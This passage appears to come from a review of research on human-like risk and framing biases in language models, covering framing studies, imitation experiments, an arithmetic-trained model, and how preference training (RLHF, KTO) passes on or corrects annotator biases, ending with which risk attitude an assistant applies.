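| Border dispute | Military | 0.24 to 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Maritime crisis | Military | 0.23 to 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Border dispute, in French | Military | −0.16 to 0.45 | 0.19 |
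| Trade route | Military | −0.36 to 0.08 | −0.04 |

Payne's abstract reports far larger framing effects in military scenarios than in civilian ones. The figures do not support this in general, because the largest effect by a wide margin is in the championship game, a civilian scenario. Military scenarios did more consistently produce effects in the same direction as in humans, and among effects in that direction, the military ones are far larger if the game is excluded.

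There is good reason to leave out the coaching scenario, because its two versions describe different situations, whereas Kahneman and Tversky described the same outcomes in two ways. In the gain version the score is level with two minutes to play, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach who is behind has a reason to take risks that a coach in a level game does not, and GPT-4o gave this reason when it chose the most aggressive play. Several other scenarios have the same fault to a lesser degree. In the career scenario, for example, the worker is in a declining industry in one version and faces growing fields in the other.

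Payne argues that the variation between scenarios rules out simple memorization of the literature, since a model that had only learned "gamble when losing" would do so everywhere. This is a fair argument against a crude script, but the variation is equally hard to reconcile with a general disposition, which should not reverse when the subject changes from borders to careers. Payne thinks models acquire heuristics from language and that different kinds of language activate different ones. This could be true, but it yields few predictions unless someone can say in advance which subjects will produce which heuristic.

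In another condition, Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation and tested GPT-4o and o3. The framing effect disappeared. Both models declared themselves indifferent between the options in at least 98% of answers, and Payne concludes that the bias is in the language. But the prompt also defined the value of each change as:

V(Δ) = Δ

and asked for the action with the highest expected V. This is an instruction to weigh gains and losses equally and maximize expected value, so a model that solved the exercise correctly could not show the bias. A fairer test would remove the story and leave the model free to choose. When Payne required a single choice, both models always took the sure option. That may be ordinary risk aversion, but the sure option was also always first on the list.

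### Imitation of behavior described in the prompt

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested imitation directly by telling GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct how people behave and then asking the models for their own choices. They ran 100 separate sessions for each model in each condition.

Study 1 used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchanged one to one. The models read that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of one currency or 10 of the other and a safe sum in a single currency. When the safe sum was also 10, 37.5% of sessions showed the reported preference by taking the safe sum only in the currency people preferred. When the safe sum was 5, so that taking it halved the expected payoff, 17% still did so.

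In Study 2 the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This is almost no evidence that people value Tenits more, since anyone who valued the two currencies equally would take the larger number. The models still favored the chosen currency about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o interpreted the choices as a real preference in every session.

Study 3 was about loss aversion. The models read about an experiment in which people could accept or reject coin flips that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. The experiment had either 43 or 10,583 participants, who were either loss averse or gain-seeking. The models then decided whether to accept the same coin flips. In Study 4, they read the abstract of one of three real meta-analyses before deciding on a slightly longer list of coin flips. The table gives the average λ for most of the conditions.

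| Text in the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 loss-averse people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 loss-averse people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Sample size made no significant difference, which suggests that the models copied the reported behavior without considering how reliable it was. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no paper in the prompt. With full papers it ranged from 1.08 to 1.52, a smaller spread than with abstracts. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers on biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models.

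The figure of 1.09 needs some care. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated λ from the smallest loss a model rejected and the largest it accepted:

λ = ½(6 / smallest rejected loss + 6 / largest accepted loss)

A model that accepts every favorable coin flip but declines the even one accepts a loss of $5 and rejects a loss of $6, so its λ is ½(6/6 + 6/5) = 1.10. If it also accepts the even flip and rejects a loss of $7, its λ is 0.93. A model that purely follows expected value would therefore score about 1.09 if it usually declined the even flip, and the difference between 1.09 and 1.04 could come entirely from that one item. A λ of 1.79 means refusing flips with a clearly positive expected value, so the even flip alone cannot explain it.

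A more serious objection is that the instructions differed between conditions. In Study 4, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models to answer using "only" the information provided, but left this line out when there was no paper. With an abstract about how people weigh losses, a model may reasonably treat that line as an instruction to answer as those people would. The rise to 1.79 may therefore reflect the instruction rather than a change in the model's preferences. Study 3 found an effect without the line, so the instruction cannot explain everything. But Study 3 also gave the models the majority answer to each coin flip before they faced it, which made copying easy.

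Putting a paper in a prompt also differs from training on it. In the prompt, its abstract is the only evidence in front of the model, while in training it is one document among a vast number, some of which contradict it. GPT-4o's training text very probably included many reports that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, yet the model weighed them about equally (λ close to 1) when the prompt contained no paper. This suggests that training on such reports is not enough to produce loss aversion. A direct test would train some copies of a model on papers reporting strong loss aversion and others on papers reporting weak loss aversion, then offer them all the same gambles with no paper in the prompt.

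Models can also imitate people inaccurately. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini predicted real participants' lottery choices from their age, gender, education and income. Both models predicted more risk aversion than the participants showed. A model that exaggerates people's caution when imitating them could therefore be more biased than they are.

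### A model trained only on arithmetic

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, removed all human behavior from the training text. They trained a model of about 10 million parameters on one million equations of the kind needed to calculate expected values, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. In the main version, each probability and sum of money appeared about as often as it does in real life, so small sums were much more common than large ones and probabilities clustered near 0 and 1.

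Zhu and colleagues gave the model the expected-value calculations for each pair of gambles and extracted its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its input. They then fitted a regression from the embeddings to people's choices, so the model itself never chose between gambles. The regression accounted for 70.8% of the variance in a large set of human choices, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory and 31.6% for the difference in expected value. A neural network trained directly on the human choices reached 82.7%.

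Zhu and colleagues also found the curves of prospect theory in the embeddings. They reduced the embeddings to one dimension and fitted the theory's usual formulas, which gave a γ of 0.58 for probability weighting and a λ of 1.4 for loss aversion. Versions of the model trained on evenly distributed numbers had fewer of these distortions. Human-like curves can thus arise from how often different numbers appear in the training data, even when a model has no published problems to recall or human behavior to imitate. This makes it more plausible that the biases of large models come from a general disposition.

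Predicting human choices from the arithmetic model's embeddings does not show that the model is biased, because the regression learned from human choices which features of the embeddings mattered. Some of the predictive power also depends little on correct arithmetic. When Zhu and colleagues removed the answers from the training equations and randomized the signs, the embeddings still explained 61.4% of the variance, more than prospect theory did. The arithmetic mattered much more on a second, smaller set of choices, where the same change cut the figure from 65.5% to 33.8%, well below prospect theory's 54.2%. On both sets, a model trained on evenly spread numbers predicted choices almost as well as one trained on realistic numbers, although the two did not produce the same curves.

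Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's departures from expected value may be mostly calculation errors. If the same is true of language models, the biases should shrink as models calculate better. This fits the finding that reasoning models' choices closely match expected value in simple lotteries. Calculation errors cannot explain framing effects, however, because two descriptions of the same gamble lead to the same equation.

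Large language models may have general dispositions that differ from human ones. The base model that Marks and Vollberg examined rated gains more strongly than equal losses, which is hard to explain as imitation of a literature that mostly reports the reverse. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) examined Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google. The model's preferences among gambles with three possible outcomes matched neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory with typical human parameters.

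## What training on human preferences does to these biases

Developers use preference training to make a model favor answers that people judge better or more acceptable. If those people share the biases that Kahneman and Tversky described, the training could pass them on to the model. It could also weaken the biases if people tend to reward careful reasoning. However, most experiments compare a base model with a finished one, so they can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other training stages in between.

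### Which stage of training matters

An early study, *Instructed to Bias* (2023), reported that instruction-tuned models usually showed stronger biases than their base models, including a stronger certainty effect. Instruction datasets seemed a likely source because they contain many answers written by people. But even when a bias appears only after tuning, the tuning could be bringing out a tendency already present in the base model.

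Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of the base model from those of the instruction data with a method they call cross-tuning. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset associated with each (Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5). They tuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models should show similar biases if they share the source of those biases, whether that is the base model or the instruction data.

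The scores of each model form a list of 32 numbers, and the distance between two lists shows how much the models' biases differ. To compare ways of grouping the models, Itzhak and colleagues used several measures, including the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a model's average distance to the others in its own group, and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means no separation. Grouping the models by base gave an average score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern.

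The base model therefore matters more than the instruction data, but the groups are not clearly separated. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases, so models that shared a base were only about 11% closer. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so their training text may not fully explain the difference between them.

Tuning moved OLMo's score for the certainty effect from 0.00 to −0.13, away from the human direction, and raised T5's from 0.09 to 0.17. After the swap, most models based on OLMo still had negative scores on the biases on which the two models had differed, and most based on T5 had positive ones. The base model seems to influence which way tuning moves a bias, even when it shows almost none of that bias before tuning.

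Both datasets contain example answers for the model to learn from, so this experiment does not test preference training. The Olmo 3 checkpoints that Ge and colleagues examined do include preference training, but reasoning training, rather than preference training, seemed to separate the two groups of models.

### Why "less human-like" does not mean "less biased"

Binz and Schulz, who ran the early tests on GPT-3, later worked with a much larger team on *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). The team assembled Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, and measured how much probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses.

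Post-trained models predicted people less accurately than their base models did. The average difference was d = 0.11 for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training, where d is in standard deviations and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The gap for instruction tuning widened across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people.

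Further training does not necessarily have this effect. Centaur, a model tuned on human responses from part of the collection, predicted behavior in new tasks better than its base model (d = 0.28). Binz and colleagues suggest that the usual training rewards correct answers and so overwrites the shortcuts and errors that base models learn from human text.

A worse score need not mean less bias, however, because the measure penalizes a model for departing from human behavior in any direction. Suppose 80% of people take a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, as in Kahneman and Tversky's study. If a model gives the sure sum a probability q, its average penalty per response is:

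−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when q is 0.8. It is 1.33 for a model that mostly follows expected value (q = 0.2) and 1.38 for one that almost always takes the sure sum (q = 0.999). These two penalties are nearly the same, although the first model is much less risk averse than people and the second is much more risk averse.

Binz and colleagues checked whether post-trained models had simply become overconfident. If that were the only change, the models would still have picked the most common human answer as often as their base models did, and they did not. Overconfidence is therefore not the whole explanation, but the result does not show whether a given bias shrank, grew or reversed. Kraishan suggests that preference training pushes models past neutrality, which would also make them less human-like.

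Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, distinguish predicting what people do from predicting what they should do. They compared base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining and negotiation. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, the post-trained model did better in 62 of 90 comparisons.

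Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that post-training shifts predictions toward textbook behavior, which makes them more accurate when people roughly follow the textbook and less accurate when people bluff or retaliate. Results from one-shot games support this. Post-trained models again predicted people better in these games, and their predictions were closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28 for base models. The researchers did not compare the lottery predictions with expected value in the same way, so the post-trained models may have done better on lotteries just because they understood the questions better.

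The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training made predictions worse in every domain. The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict. Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which ignores overconfidence. If 60%, 70% and 80% of people choose the first option in three problems, a model that predicts 10%, 50% and 90% correlates perfectly with those choice rates, although its probabilities are badly wrong. Post-training could therefore make a model better at predicting which lotteries people find more attractive while making its probabilities less accurate.

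### How annotators' biases could enter

In the usual form of preference training, annotators compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, on the assumption that:

P(annotator prefers A) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Researchers use the same choice rule to fit prospect theory, with the values of prospects where this formula has rewards. β again measures consistency. The formula allows for random mistakes, which cancel out over many comparisons, but it has no term for a mistake that most annotators share.

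Suppose the prompt is Kahneman and Tversky's framing problem, answer A recommends the gamble and answer B recommends the sure sum. Suppose also that annotators judge the advice as the 1979 respondents chose for themselves, so that 16% prefer A in the gain version and 69% in the loss version. With β at 1, the fitted reward differences are:

gain version: r_A − r_B = ln(0.16 / 0.84) = −1.66

loss version: r_A − r_B = ln(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.80

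The outcomes are the same in both versions, so consistent scoring of the advice would give the same reward difference in each. Instead, the fitted reward difference changes by 2.46 between versions, exactly the log-odds difference that measured the framing effect in people. More annotators would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the effect.

Developers next train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If c is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is:

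new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/c)

If the odds of recommending the gamble are equal in the two versions before training, training with c at 1 makes them almost 12 times higher in the loss version than in the gain version. With c at 0.5, they become about 137 times higher. A weak penalty can therefore leave a model more biased than its annotators. Shapira and colleagues use the same formula to explain why post-trained models concentrate on answers that annotators approve of.

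Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving each comparison its own β. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of preference training just described.) Another language model estimates the probability D that the annotator's preferred answer reflects a bias, and the formula is:

β = σ(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. A comparison with β near 0 has almost no influence on the reward model. Because D depends on the answer the annotator chose, a sound judgment on a misleading question keeps its full weight.

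A little calculus shows why β has to vary. Suppose three comparisons favor the biased answer for every one that favors the unbiased answer, and let Δ be the reward of the biased answer minus that of the unbiased one. The training loss is:

L = −3 ln σ(β_b Δ) − ln σ(−β_u Δ)

β_b applies to the biased judgments and β_u to the unbiased ones. The slope of L at Δ = 0 is (β_u − 3β_b)/2, so training favors the unbiased answer only if β_u is more than three times β_b. If the two are equal, training favors the biased answer whatever their value.

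The experiments support this. Horter and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the bias benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, using simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased answer. The table shows how often the trained model gave the unbiased answer to new questions. Without this training, the model did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased to unbiased judgments | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
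| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did no better than fixing it at 1 when the ratio was 3 to 1. The adjusted method also raised Qwen3-8B's share of unbiased answers from 45.8% to 60.0%. It barely changed Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

The method can only remove biases that the judging model recognizes. The adjusted method beat the fixed one by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but the gain was at most one point on the four where it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues simulated the annotators, so their results don't show how common such biases are in real preference data.

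Loss aversion is a particular problem because the benchmark's scoring sometimes treats a gamble as the "unbiased" answer even when it has a lower expected value than the alternative. Training on such items would teach a model to take bad gambles.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built prospect theory into the training method itself. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization does not need pairs of answers, only single answers that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable. For an answer y to a prompt x, the method starts from:

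r = ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

This is positive if the model being trained, π, has become more likely to give the answer than the original model, π_ref. The value of the answer is then:

v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is desirable

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the answer is undesirable

The training loss is the average of λ_D − v for desirable answers and λ_U − v for undesirable ones. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model now gives, and it measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the original. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts. If training raises r for good and bad answers alike, z₀ rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

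The formula keeps prospect theory's reference point and S-shaped value curve, but replaces the power function with σ, which is easier to optimize. It drops probability weighting because annotators never see a model's probabilities. Two weights, λ_D and λ_U, replace λ, and setting λ_U to about twice λ_D would mimic human loss aversion.

That setting did not work well. Ethayarajh and colleagues held λ_U at 1, varied λ_D and tested the trained models on school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), programming (HumanEval) and general knowledge (MMLU).

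| λ_D (with λ_U = 1) | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 | 57.4 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 | 58.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 | 58.5 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 | 58.1 |

Weighting desirable and undesirable answers equally worked best on three of the four tests, and the most loss-averse setting was by far the worst on BIG-Bench Hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones, after adjusting for unequal numbers of each. They suggest that giving undesirable answers more weight may suit tasks where avoiding bad answers matters most, such as preventing toxic output.

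The gains and losses in this method are good and bad answers, as the people judging them would experience them, so a high λ_U would not by itself make the trained model loss averse about money. If those people mark advice to accept favorable bets as desirable, the model will learn to give that advice even when λ_U is high. The method also doesn't filter out a bias that most annotators share. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when annotators disagree about two answers, an update with equal weights favors the one the majority prefers.

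### Whose risk attitude an assistant should apply

An assistant that chooses an investment or an insurance policy for someone has to apply some attitude to risk, even if nobody picked one deliberately. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this default in 12 models. They offered pairs of portfolios, each with an expected return m and a standard deviation s in percent, and fitted the formula:

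V = m − ρ(s² + m²)

A positive ρ means risk aversion. All 12 models were risk averse, but ρ ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. If one portfolio returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, the formula ranks the riskier one higher when ρ is below 0.0066. Qwen3-8B would therefore choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral would not.

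Following expected value would remove this arbitrariness, and it does better over many small decisions. Someone with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters would refuse an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, because they would want a possible gain of about $274. But if an assistant accepted 100 independent bets like this, the user would gain $2,500 on average and end up with a loss less than 2% of the time. The user might well refuse each bet on its own and still be glad to have the whole series.

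This argument depends on the bets being small, numerous and independent. A family that stakes its savings on one favorable gamble may lose them and be unable to play the other 99. Caution is rational there even under ordinary expected utility theory, because an extra dollar matters more to someone who has lost nearly everything.

Risk aversion need not be an error, which is a reason to follow the user's own attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster argue that when two goals conflict, such as higher returns and lower risk, only a preference can settle the choice. An assistant that ignores the user's preference therefore substitutes its own. The same applies to loss aversion if losses hurt more than equal gains please. The evidence for this is weak for small sums, because people rated the two about equally in the task that Marks and Vollberg used.

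Horter and colleagues acknowledge that correcting people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but defend it where experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Their defense is strong for the Linda problem, where the popular answer is mathematically impossible. It also holds for framing effects, because someone who wants the gamble under one description and the sure sum under the other has given the assistant no consistent preference to follow. It is much weaker for loss aversion, which can be consistent. If a user understands the odds and still wants to avoid a large loss, the assistant has a good reason to avoid it.

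An assistant has to know a user's attitude to risk before it can follow it, and demographic details are a poor guide. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave two small models 400 invented personas. Llama 3 8B classed 94.5% of the women as risk averse but only 24.5% of the men. Surveys do find women more risk averse on average, but a split this extreme looks more like a stereotype. The difference disappeared when the models chose between gambles in character. The fitted λ was about 0.5 for both sexes with Llama and about 1.03 for both with OLMo 2.

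Liu and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of statements, one that matched the persona's risk attitude and one that didn't, and reported a clear improvement. But the labels for each persona came from the same kind of classification, so the training could reinforce that classification's stereotypes. In Psych-201, adding details such as a participant's age, gender and education hardly changed how well models predicted that person's responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Asking users about their attitude to risk, or observing their past choices, is likely to work better.

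Developers can set a model's risk attitude quite precisely once they know what it is, at least in narrow settings. Buchanan and Foster tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose default ρ was about 0.009, toward targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new portfolios, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. The models answered with a single letter, so this does not show that the setting would last through a long chain of reasoning.

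*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* describes a way to shift a model's attitude to risk without retraining it. The researchers had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct make 3,000 choices between gambles, then used regression to find a direction in its internal activations that tracked its preferences. Adding that direction to the activations while the model ran made the model more willing to gamble, and subtracting it made the model less willing.

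Beyond gambles, the same adjustment changed how risky the model rated 150 real-world activities, from bungee jumping to passing off someone else's work as one's own. When pushed strongly toward risk-seeking, the model described stealing a cable TV connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. An assistant adjusted this way to suit a bold investor might also play down dangers that the investor would want to hear about.
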